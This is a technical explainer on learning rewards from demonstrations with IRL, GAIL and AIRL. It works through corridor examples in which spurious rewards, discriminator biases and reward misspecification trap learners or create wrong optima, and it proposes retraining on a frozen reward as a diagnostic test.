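Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of taking corridor A is exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)), where rA and rB are the total rewards along corridors A and B. If seven demonstrations go through A and three through B, the likelihood is highest when this probability equals 0.7, which gives rA − rB = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The fitted reward is higher for corridor A, although the expert had no preference.

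| Split of ten demonstrations | Probability | Spurious difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 to 4 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 7 to 3 | 23% | 0.85 |
| 8 to 2 | 9% | 1.39 |
| 9 to 1 | 2% | 2.20 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.2% | No finite value |

Ten demonstrations have a 34% chance of splitting 7 to 3 or more unevenly at a fork, so in a house with many forks, several will have such a split. More demonstrations reduce the typical error slowly, from about 0.63 with ten to 0.2 with a hundred.

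The split determines only the difference between the totals. The fit could spread 0.85 evenly over the tiles of corridor A or put all of it on one tile. If the robot can stand still on that tile and collect the reward at every step, standing there is worth 8.5 with γ = 0.9. Reward learning will correct the reward if the learner tries standing there during the fitting, because the expert did not. As with the cupboard, an exact solver would try it only if nothing else were worth more.

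Sharing one network among many tasks should average out some of these errors. A random preference for the left-hand corridor in one house might cancel a preference for the right-hand one in another. The preferences would not cancel if the demonstrations came from a solver that broke ties by always taking the first action on its list, because every fork would then split 10 to 0 in the same direction. The learned difference between the two branches would keep growing for as long as training continued. The identifiability result for optimal experts avoids this case by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time.

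### Estimating the normalising constant

The normalising constant Z in the maximum-entropy model is a sum over all possible trajectories. Most environments have far too many trajectories to compute this sum exactly, so the engineer estimates it from a sample.

The estimate can be very poor. Suppose reaching the bowl in the corridor earns 10 and everything else earns 0. Of the sixteen four-move sequences, the one that reaches the bowl contributes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 to the sum and the other fifteen contribute 1 each, so Z is about 22,041. If the engineer draws ten sequences at random, there is a 52% chance that none of them reaches the bowl, and the estimate of Z is then 16.

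The part of the gradient that comes from Z lowers the reward for behaviour to which the model assigns high probability but which the expert avoids. If the sample misses such behaviour, the reward for that behaviour stays too high. Sampling from a trained learner instead of from random moves reduces this error, because the learner is trained to reach high rewards. But if the learner has never found the cupboard, the sample will include nothing from inside it.

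### Why a discriminator makes a poor frozen reward

Adversarial methods avoid computing Z by training a classifier. For a fixed learner, the best possible classifier outputs D = ρE / (ρE + ρL). Its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal log ρE − log ρL, so they depend on the current learner as much as on the expert.

In the corridor example, the expert visits each of the five cells once in four moves. The table gives the log-odds of the best discriminator against three learners: one that moves at random, one that walks to cell 4 and then turns back to cell 3, and one that behaves exactly like the expert.

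| Cell | Random learner | Learner that turns back | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.47 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +2.77 | No upper limit | 0 |

The demonstrations are the same in all three columns, but the reward for cell 3 is positive, negative or zero depending on the learner.

If the bowl ends the episode, freezing the scores from the random learner can reward a new learner more for never finishing, even though those scores rise all the way to the bowl. From cell 3, the new learner can get about 4.2 by finishing or about 11 by shuttling between cells 4 and 3 forever. In adversarial training, the discriminator would soon be trained on the shuttling and lower those scores, but a frozen discriminator can't be updated.

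Freezing the scores at the end of successful training is no better. When the imitator is perfect, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere along the route, so GAIL's reward is the same in all those cells and gives a new learner no incentive to move from one to another. The discriminator has no current data off the route.

With a perfect imitator, AIRL keeps more information, because its learned function f is the soft advantage. But the advantage describes the expert's decisions, not the goal, so if someone moves the bowl to cell 1, the old advantage still penalises steps to the left.

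AIRL therefore tries to split f into a reward g and a shaping term, f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so that only g needs to transfer. Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, moves are deterministic, the environment is sufficiently connected (which rules out cases like the chessboard), and the learner matches the expert exactly. The guarantee does not hold if any condition fails. When moves are random, an exact fit may not exist, because AIRL's score generally depends on where the robot lands and the soft advantage does not. Real training can only approach an exact match, so the score still depends on how far the discriminator and the learner have progressed in training against each other.

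A discriminator can also forget what it learned about behavior the learner has stopped producing. Suppose an early learner pushes at the wall and the discriminator learns to score this low. Once the learner stops, wall pushes disappear from the training data, and later changes to the network's shared parameters can raise their score again. If training continues, the learner may return to the wall, and the discriminator can relearn the low score. If the discriminator is frozen before it relearns, the new policy is trained on the wrong score.

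In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained the discriminator on stored past behaviour instead of only the latest. This keeps abandoned behaviour in the data, which should limit forgetting, though their purpose was to reduce interactions with the environment. Their method needed about a tenth as many on average.

### Irrelevant visual cues

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's data and the learner's to tell them apart, including differences unrelated to the task. This becomes a bigger problem as the learner improves. In a block-lifting task, for example, only the expert lifts the block at first, so the block's height separates the two sets of data well. Once the learner can lift the block too, height no longer separates them well, and the discriminator has to rely on whatever other differences remain.

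*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations of each task. Each episode lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step on which the task was complete.

A version of GAIL that ended episodes early when the learner began to succeed scored about 165 points on lifting a red block. Adding two irrelevant blocks to the table cut the score to about 30. The discriminators had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. The learner's episodes began with other layouts, so the discriminators could distinguish them from the demonstrations however well the robot lifted the block.

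Two checks support this diagnosis. When the researchers drew the starting layouts for the learner's training from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the learner, and the same method did much better. They also recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator scored the original demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below one half, so it classified the expert's successes as the learner's behaviour.

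Ordinary regularisation, which makes a network less sensitive to detail, does not solve this problem. The discriminator needs the red block's position in the image to determine whether the robot is lifting it, but should ignore the positions of the other two blocks. General-purpose regularisation does not treat the blocks differently. The researchers instead penalised the discriminator for distinguishing demonstrations from the robot's own attempts based on the opening frames of an episode, which raised the score with the extra blocks to about 180.

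Appearance can have the same effect. Żołna and colleagues changed the colour of the expert's gripper to imitate the scratches and wear that real robots pick up between recording and training, and GAIL performed worse at lifting.

They did not freeze these discriminators and retrain new policies on them, but the held-out demonstrations indicate that the reward would be low in every new layout, even for a perfect lift. It would be more nearly uniform than the speckled rewards from the houses.

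Such cues were probably less of a problem in the household experiment. Its images contained object labels instead of colours, and the expert and the learner worked in the same house on each task, so a feature present throughout the episode, such as the number of rooms, adds equally to both terms of the maximum-entropy gradient and cancels. A feature present only near the goal does not cancel, so if a plant stands beside the fruit bowl in several training houses, the network can learn to reward plants.

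### Rewards for staying alive

The formula that turns a discriminator's output into a reward can add its own bias. GAIL implementations often use −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another common choice is log D, which is never positive. Ending an episode is equivalent to earning zero reward from then on, so a learner gains by prolonging the episode under −log(1 − D) and by ending it early under log D.

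Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the task never ends, because it is a special case of potential-based shaping, but it can change the best policy if the task can end. If every move in the corridor earns an extra 2, going straight to the bowl is worth 14.2 and wandering forever is worth 20. Any constant above about 1.1 makes avoiding the bowl the best policy. Better exploration would only help the learner find this wrong optimum.

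Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner returns from 2 to 1 once before finishing the same route. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, so D = 1/2 and the reward, −ln(1 − D), is about 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is about 1.10. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so its reward is roughly zero. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the route with the loop. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last one.

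In some tasks the same bias can be mistaken for successful imitation. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose usual reward includes a bonus for every step it survives. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it using a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output one half, which gives a reward of 0.69 per step. The robot used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on a task like Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward contains any information about the expert.

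The researchers tested the positive reward, −log(1 − D), on two tasks that call for speed. They recorded 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for a block or pushing one block against another. Without a correction for the end of the episode, the learner completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour. Learning a separate reward for the state after the episode ends fixed this.

AIRL's log-odds rewards can be positive or negative, but they are still biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most of the learner's rewards are negative, and the learner often ends the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

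The bias matters just as much once the reward is frozen. A perfect discriminator, frozen and converted with −log(1 − D), gives a reward of 0.69 for every move in the corridor. Wandering along the corridor forever then has a return of 6.9, compared with 2.4 for walking to the bowl.

### Imperfect experts and wrong models of choice

To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL method needs a model of how the expert chooses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual ones. The expert may be optimal, may follow the maximum-entropy model, or may be Boltzmann-rational, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a higher β means fewer errors. People fit none of these exactly, and researchers can tell human demonstrations from synthetic ones. Where the model is wrong, the method attributes the expert's habits and limitations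 to the reward.

Suppose an expert can have an apple worth 6 now or a bowl of fruit worth 10 three steps later. The expert is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, so the bowl is worth only 5.12 now and the expert takes the apple. An engineer who assumes that the expert is optimal with a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the apple is worth at least 0.73 times as much as the bowl, when the true ratio is 0.6. A new robot with a discount factor of 0.9 should choose the bowl, which is worth 7.29 to it now. But if the robot is trained on the inferred reward, the bowl is worth no more to it than the apple.

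Mistakes about the expert's options have a similar effect. If a door was locked but the engineer thinks it was open, the expert's detour looks like a preference for the longer route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such errors, called choice-set misspecification, can be catastrophic.

Maximum likelihood tends to give more reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including the bad habits of unskilled ones. If most operators of a robot arm pause before grasping, the pause earns a reward. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail even when the algorithm is told how skilled each demonstrator is and expects more mistakes from the weaker ones. They construct data in which a mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal, but a policy optimized for any reward the method can return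 still falls short of the true optimum by a fixed amount. Their alternative does not model how demonstrators choose actions. It keeps every reward under which each demonstrator is within a stated margin of optimal, so adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set. The engineer has to know the margins, and the set can still contain the constant reward.

To measure how much a wrong model matters in general, we need a distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between their values is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how they rank policies. A reward and the same reward multiplied by a hundred are far apart but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore standardize each reward first. Among all versions that differ only by shaping or by how the reward is divided among random outcomes, they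 choose the one with the smallest values overall and rescale it to length one. Their distance is half the ordinary distance between the two standardized rewards. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

They call a model of how the expert chooses robust if the inferred reward stays within a given distance of the true one even when the expert actually chooses in some other specified way. In their 2024 analysis, they conclude that the usual models are highly sensitive, since "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the reward. More data would not help, because the analysis already assumes that the learner observes the expert's policy perfectly. The result covers the worst case and doesn't show how large the error usually is. They were also mainly interested in learning what people want, and they point out that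 for imitation the inferred reward need not match the expert's real intentions, as long as it helps the learner imitate. Retraining in a new environment falls somewhere between these two uses, because the reward has to be right about situations in which there is nothing to imitate.

The maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert makes occasional mistakes, so even a perfect expert can violate it, and the household demonstrations came from an optimal policy. Suppose the only adjustable number in the corridor is the reward R for reaching the bowl in four moves, and every demonstration goes straight there. The probability of the demonstrated sequence is e^R / (e^R + 15). It is 99.93% at R = 10 and keeps rising as R grows, so the likelihood has no maximum. The learned R therefore depends on when the engineer stops training rather than on how much the bowl is worth. If something similar happened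 in the houses, the IRL rewards would have had an arbitrary scale, which is one possible reason DQN had more trouble with them than with the regressed rewards.

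## How small errors keep a learner from a distant goal

An error too small to mislead an exact solver can still trap a learner that explores by trial and error. The largest error an exact solver can tolerate depends on the size of the goal's reward and the length of the episode.

### How much error an exact solver tolerates

Suppose reaching the goal truly earns 10, everything else earns 0, and each learned reward is off by at most δ. Over an episode of H steps, the errors can change a route's total by at most Hδ. At worst, they take Hδ away from every route that reaches the goal and add Hδ to one that misses it. Reaching the goal still scores higher if

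10 − Hδ > Hδ, that is, 2Hδ < 10.

With the 30-step episodes of the household experiment, δ can be as large as 0.167, or one sixtieth of the goal's reward. (With a discount of 0.99 and a goal reached only on the last step, the limit is about 0.14.) The limit is lower for longer episodes, falling to 0.0125 at 400 steps.

In the houses, Q-iteration failed on about a third of the training tasks. On those tasks, the errors in the IRL reward, relative to its value at the goal, must have exceeded this limit.

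### A corridor with one artefact

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor that extends far in both directions. It has 30 steps, each one cell left or right. Reaching the goal in cell +20 earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. An error in the learned reward adds 0.05 for each step that ends in cell −1 or −2, so a robot that moves back and forth between those cells for the whole episode collects 1.5.

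Walking straight to the goal earns 10, so an exact solver has no difficulty reaching it. If the solver tracks the remaining steps and does not discount future rewards, it finds a slightly better plan, collecting 0.45 from the artefact in the first nine steps and reaching the goal on the last. Loitering would beat walking straight to the goal only if the artefact gave more than a third of a point per step.

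A learner with no information moves at random. It reaches the goal at cell +20 in about one episode in 5,200, but visits cell −1 in 86% of episodes. The first figure comes from the reflection principle. If the walk continues after reaching the goal, 142,506 of the 2³⁰ equally likely sequences of 30 steps end exactly at +20 and 31,931 end beyond it. Each sequence that ends beyond +20 has a mirror image that reaches +20 but ends short of it, so the 31,931 are counted twice, for a total of 206,368 sequences that reach the goal.

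Q-learning starting from zero soon learns that stepping left from cell 0 earns a reward. The higher estimates then spread to neighbouring cells until left has the higher estimate everywhere between the start and the goal. With ε-greedy exploration and ε = 0.1, the learner then acts at random one time in ten, and half of those actions go right, so it steps right with probability 0.05. It needs at least twenty such steps to reach the goal. The probability of getting there in a 30-step episode is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. At a billion episodes per second, that would take about a billion years on average.

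That figure assumes the learner has formed a preference in all twenty cells. If it still moved at random beyond cell 10, it would need ten steps against its preference to get there, and the probability of taking ten in a row is about 10⁻¹³.

The artefact practically stops learning that would otherwise be slow. Without it, all estimates stay at zero until the first success, so a learner that breaks ties at random keeps wandering and reaches the goal after 5,200 episodes on average.

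The two can be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. Without the artefact, the learner has a 17% chance of reaching the goal at least once in 1,000 episodes and a 98% chance in 20,000. The same difficulty arose with the unshaped DQN in the houses.

An ε-greedy learner favours the action with the higher estimate, however small the difference, so an artefact of 0.001 would trap it as well. *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a benchmark of this kind, a chain of N states with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0.001 next to the start. The paper describes the near end as a local optimum that is hard to escape.

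The sign of the error matters more than its size. A mistaken penalty in cells −1 and −2 would nearly double the learner's chance of reaching the goal, because the learner would avoid those cells.

### In what sense this is a local optimum

The exact problem has no local minima, although Fu and colleagues used that term for the behaviour that learners settle on. Any policy that is not optimal has at least one state where changing only the action taken there gives a higher return from that state. For the loitering policy, that state is cell 19, where a step to the right earns 10. After this change, stepping right becomes worthwhile from cell 18, then from cell 17, and so on back to the start. An exact solver finds these improvements because it updates every cell.

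The learner evaluates a policy by its return from cell 0. Changing the action in cell 19 doesn't affect this return, because the robot never gets there. Changing only the action in cell 0 makes things worse, because the robot then moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 and earns nothing. The return rises above 1.5 only after the action has changed in all twenty cells from 0 to 19.

Loitering is therefore a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy increases the return from the start. Learning also gets stuck there, because a learner gathers data mainly around its current behaviour. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes ε-greedy exploration as sampling mostly from the "neighborhood" of the greedy policy.

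### The policy-gradient version

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return, rather than choosing the action with the highest estimated value. In the simplest version for the corridor, the policy has one parameter, the probability p of stepping right, which is the same in every cell.

| Probability of stepping right | Expected reward from the goal | Expected reward from the artefact | Total |
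|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.0001 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At p = 50%, the goal contributes +0.08 to the slope of the expected return and the artefact contributes −0.90, so gradient ascent lowers p. It stops at about 44%, where the return is 0.34. The learner would reach the goal only if it started with p above about 59%.

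The calculation uses the exact gradient, so this trap doesn't depend on bad luck in sampling. Without the artefact, that gradient would point to the right from the beginning.

The problem is worse for a real learner, which has to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. A batch of 100 random episodes has a 98% chance of containing no visit to the goal, and such a batch provides no information about the goal. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in robot manipulation, where a robot that never reaches the goal receives no reward and cannot improve its policy.

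They also give an example of a learner that gets stuck without any noise in its reward. A robot arm has to put a ring on a peg, and its reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg. The arm learns to place the ring beside the peg, but never learns to lift it over the top first. Putting the ring on the peg would earn a higher reward, but the arm would first have to move the ring further from the bottom of the peg, which lowers the reward.

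### How exploration cost grows with distance

The number of random episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with the distance to the reward. In the chain that *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses, a random policy reaches the last of N states with probability 2^−(N−1), so each additional state doubles the expected number of episodes. The paper presents the chain as representative of tasks with sparse rewards and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard to explore.

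Reaching the goal once may not be enough. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain in which each success teaches the learner the right action in only one more state, beginning next to the goal. For a goal n steps away, the expected cost is at least

2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

of which the first success accounts for about half. With n = 20, the total is about a million. An algorithm that stores and replays past experience, as DQN does, can pass the value of the goal back through several states after a single success.

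Exponential growth occurs only when episodes are just a little longer than the shortest route, or when mistakes send the learner back to the start. A random walk covers a distance d in roughly d² steps if the episode is long enough. In the corridor, the chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.02% with 30 steps to about 1% with 60, 5% with 100 and 32% with 400.

But longer episodes also give the learner more time to collect reward from the artefact. Beyond 200 steps, loitering earns more reward than walking straight to the goal, unless rewards are discounted. For a policy that ignores the remaining time, loitering would then be the optimum under the learned reward, rather than a trap that keeps the learner from the optimum.

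The houses are harder to explore than the corridor because the robot has four actions and must turn as well as move. If it acts at random, it has a one in 17 million chance of following a particular route of twelve actions, although other routes may reach the same goal.

A learner's difficulty depends on how far it is from the next improvement, which is not always the goal. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent has just enough time to walk from start to goal. In the first version, only the goal gives a reward. In the second, small rewards mark the shortest route. In the third, similar small rewards lead to a corner away from the goal. An ε-greedy learner follows them, gets stuck in the corner and then needs exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

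Their analysis uses a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap, α. To calculate it, take a better policy's advantage in return and divide it by √c, where c measures how much more rarely the exploring learner visits the relevant states and actions than the policies under comparison do. α is the largest value that any better policy gives. The number of episodes the learner may spend on bad policies grows as 1/α². With A actions and H steps per episode, the two kinds of trail give

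- breadcrumbs every B steps towards the goal: α ≥ (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2);
- breadcrumbs away from the goal, once the learner collects them all: α = ½(ε/A)^(H/2).

For H = 13, ε = 0.1, four actions and a breadcrumb every three steps, 1/α² is at most about 4 × 10⁷ for the helpful trail and about 3 × 10²¹ for the distracting one. The difference shows how much the placement of the small rewards matters, although these are not predicted episode counts because the full bound has other factors.

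Each breadcrumb gives a reward only once, but a learned reward normally does so on every visit, so it can keep a learner stuck even at a place on the right route. If the artefact in the corridor were in cells +1 and +2 instead of −1 and −2, a robot moving back and forth between them would still have to take at least 18 steps against its preference.

The grid world also qualifies the claim that the artefact turns slow learning into no learning. With a reward only at the goal, α can be just as small as with the distracting trail, because a learner may start with a preference for the wrong direction for no reason. In the corridor, the learner without the artefact did better only because it broke ties at random. A neural network's initial estimates are rarely tied, so a DQN might head the wrong way even with a clean reward, at least until training changes its estimates.

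### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning often works, though it hardly ever would if random exploration always took this long. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They listed every state of 155 deterministic benchmark environments, including short versions of Atari games, and trained two algorithms on each for five million steps. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the environments, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular policy-gradient method, found one in 95.

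Their explanation starts from the value of each action under random behaviour, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and then acts at random. In about two thirds of the environments, choosing the action with the highest of these values in every state was optimal. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property (77%) and 15 of the 51 without it (29%).

They generalised this into a measure, the effective horizon, using a simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy). At each point in the episode, GORP does the following:

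1. It tries every possible sequence of k actions.
2. It follows each sequence with random moves to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times.
3. It averages the returns and commits to the first action of the best sequence.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. GORP then needs T²A^H steps of experience, where T is the length of an episode and H is now the effective horizon. In the worst case, the number of steps grows as A^T, so learning takes far fewer steps when the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

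If only one sequence of actions leads to any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. It is close to one when every correct action is rewarded, even if all the rewards arrive at the end, because random play still gets more reward after a correct action than after a wrong one. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both PPO and DQN solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps.

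The bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed, across the environments that each algorithm solved. This is about as good as using one algorithm's result to predict the other's (0.77). The bound was worse at predicting how much reward shaping would change learning time, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

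*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to random outcomes by giving each move a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The paper's new algorithm also explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those on which both failed.

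Neither study used rewards learned from demonstrations, but the measure is easy to apply to the corridor. Without the artefact, a step right from cell 0 followed by random moves is worth 0.0032, and a step left is worth 0.0006. The difference favours the correct move, but GORP would need thousands of random episodes to detect it. With the artefact, the values are 0.24 for right and 0.39 for left, and GORP has to plan thirteen steps ahead before going right looks better. Twelve steps right followed by random moves are worth 0.64, compared with 0.85 for loitering for twelve steps and then moving at random. With thirteen steps, the values are 0.96 and 0.89.

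An artefact of 0.00084 per step is enough to make left look as good as right in the values of random behaviour. But an exact solver tolerates errors of up to 0.167 in every reward, about two hundred times as large.

### When more time or more randomness would free the learner

More training helps while the learner is still wandering. Once it has settled on the artefact, the outcome depends on how much it still explores. The table shows the chance of reaching the goal for a learner that prefers left in every cell between the start and the goal.

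| ε | Chance of reaching the goal per episode | Average wait in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.2 | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 16 billion |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 44,000 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,200 |

Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the chance of reaching the goal by about three million, but the chance remains negligible. Only values close to 1 help. Q-learning can use such values because it can learn the best policy from data that a random policy collects. Many implementations start with ε = 1 and lower it during training, so the chance of success depends on how long ε stays high. If it stays at 1 for 5,200 episodes, the learner has a 63% chance of reaching the goal at least once, and a million further episodes at ε = 0.1 would add almost nothing to that chance.

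An experiment by Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, supports this. Their task had two goals in opposite directions, an easy one worth 1 and a harder one worth 10. With ε = 0.1 and low initial values, Q-learning quickly settled on the easy goal and took an extremely large number of trials to move away from it. Purely random exploration found the better policy sooner.

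The way a learner randomises its actions also affects whether it gets trapped. Softmax exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so its choices depend on how much the values differ as well as which is higher. In the corridor, stepping right instead of left wastes two steps at the artefact, which lowers the value by 0.1. With β = 1, the learner would still step right 47.5% of the time and reach the goal about once in 15,000 episodes, roughly a third as often as it would without the artefact. With β = 100, it would step right about once in 22,000 moves and be trapped even more firmly than the ε-greedy learner. The trap therefore depends on how large the artefact is relative to the randomness in the learner's choices, so the arbitrary scale of an IRL reward matters in practice.

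Optimistic initial values would change the result more reliably. Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 10, the discount is 0.99 and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The first time the learner tries an ordinary move, the estimate for that move falls to 9.9. The estimate for a move that ends at the artefact falls only to 9.95, so the learner spends longer there. But the estimate for staying there keeps falling towards 5, while the estimates for untried moves further along the corridor are still 10, so the learner eventually leaves to try them. In Lim and DeJong's task, optimistic values worked clearly better than both the other starting values and random exploration, and the advantage grew exponentially with the number of states.

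Potential-based shaping can make initial values of zero optimistic. In an example from Dann and colleagues, learning from these values takes exponential time when only reaching the goal is rewarded, but polynomial time after shaping.

A penalty for every action can have the same effect. Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing either the initial values or the reward in this way makes such goal-directed exploration tractable for Q-learning. In the corridor, the penalty must exceed the artefact. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the learner loses 0.05 each time it loiters, so its estimate for loitering falls below the zero estimates for untried moves. With a penalty of 0.02, it still gains 0.03 per step by loitering and stays trapped.

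These results rely on a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a DQN, all the estimates share the same parameters, so training on the cells near the start can lower the estimates for cells the robot has never visited. Those estimates may no longer be optimistic by the time the robot gets there.

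## Freezing the reward and training a new policy as a test

A new policy that fails at its task may be stuck in a trap or may have found a wrong optimum. Better exploration helps with the first problem but can make the second worse. An engineer can look for both by freezing the reward, training a new policy on it and comparing scores.

### Why a good original policy is weak evidence

Reward-learning methods usually train a policy alongside the reward, and researchers have often judged the reward by how well this original policy performs. But the original policy trained on a long series of rewards, each corrected in response to what the policy was doing at the time, while a new policy trains only on the last one. A finished GAIL reward may be flat along the expert's route, yet the original policy still walks to the bowl because it learned to do so from earlier rewards.

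In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested rewards learned from demonstrations in a maze where a point has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. They trained two versions of AIRL, one whose reward depends only on the state and one whose reward also depends on the action. They then trained new policies on each finished reward. The table gives average true returns, where numbers closer to zero are better.

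| Reward | Original policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both original policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but the new policies failed even though the maze hadn't changed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policy made, but not for the different moves a new policy makes when it starts from scratch. If the second version had recovered the advantage everywhere, as AIRL should with a perfect imitator, a new policy would have had guidance at every step. The score of −30.7 suggests that the learned function was far from the advantage once the point left its usual path.

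None of this matters to someone who only wants a policy for the training environment, since they can keep the original policy and throw the reward away. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method used this way is learning a policy and shouldn't be described as learning a reward.

### The steps of the test

The full test has six steps:

1. Learn the reward as usual and save the original policy.
2. Freeze the reward's parameters, along with any rescaling of its output.
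3. Start a new policy from random parameters, without the original policy's stored experience.
4. Train it on the frozen reward for at least as long as the original policy trained. Repeat this with several random seeds and, if possible, with several separately learned rewards.
5. Measure how well the original and new policies do the task.
6. Run both policies again and add up what each one earns under the frozen reward.

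The fifth step requires either the true reward or a person who can watch and judge the policies. The sixth step requires neither and takes little computing time, but researchers often skip it.

### Telling a trap from a wrong optimum

Suppose the new policy does much worse at the task than the expert. If the expert's behaviour scores higher under the learned reward, the new policy has missed something better and is probably in a trap. If the new policy scores higher, the reward itself is at fault and has a wrong optimum. (When there are no expert trajectories to score, a good original policy can stand in for the expert.)

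The corridor from the previous section shows how this test works and how it can mislead. The robot has 30 steps, and the goal in cell +20 is worth 10. In each row, the new policy moves back and forth between cells −1 and −2.

| Artefact in the learned reward | Expert's score | New policy's score | Exact solver's score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per step in cells −1 and −2 | 10 | 1.5 | 10.45, reaches the goal | Trap |
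| 0.5 per step in cells −1 and −2 | 10 | 15 | 15, never reaches the goal | Wrong optimum |
| 0.05 per step in cells −1 and −2, and 1 per step in cells −15 and −16 | 10 | 1.5 | 16.1, never reaches the goal | Both |

In the third row, the expert and the new policy have the same scores as in the first. An engineer who looked only at those two scores would improve the exploration, and the robot would then find cells −15 and −16 and stay there. The engineer can catch this by replacing the learner with an exact solver. If the solver does the task well, the learner was the problem, but if the solver fails too, better exploration can't be relied on to fix the failure.

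Fu and colleagues ran both Q-iteration and DQN on the same frozen rewards, so this check applies to their household experiment. With the IRL reward in new houses, the gap between the two scores means that on at least 28% of tasks, the best behaviour under the learned reward reached the goal but the unshaped DQN did not. Wrong optima cannot explain those failures. The DQN may have been trapped or still exploring when training stopped. A learning curve would help distinguish the two, because a trapped learner's score levels off.

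Most environments are too large for an exact solver. One substitute is to copy the original policy and continue training the copy on the frozen reward. If the copy's score under the learned reward rises while its performance on the task falls, the reward favours worse behaviour. If the copy continues to do the task well, the new policy's failure probably had more to do with its starting point than with the reward.

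### Retraining on rewards learned from preferences

To learn a reward from preferences, as McKinney and colleagues did, a labeller compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The reward is fitted on the assumption that the labeller picks clip 1 with probability

exp r(τ₁) / (exp r(τ₁) + exp r(τ₂)),

where r(τ) is the total reward in a clip. The formula is the same as the one for an expert choosing between two corridors. The labeller was a program that followed this formula using the true reward, so the researchers could measure every policy's true return.

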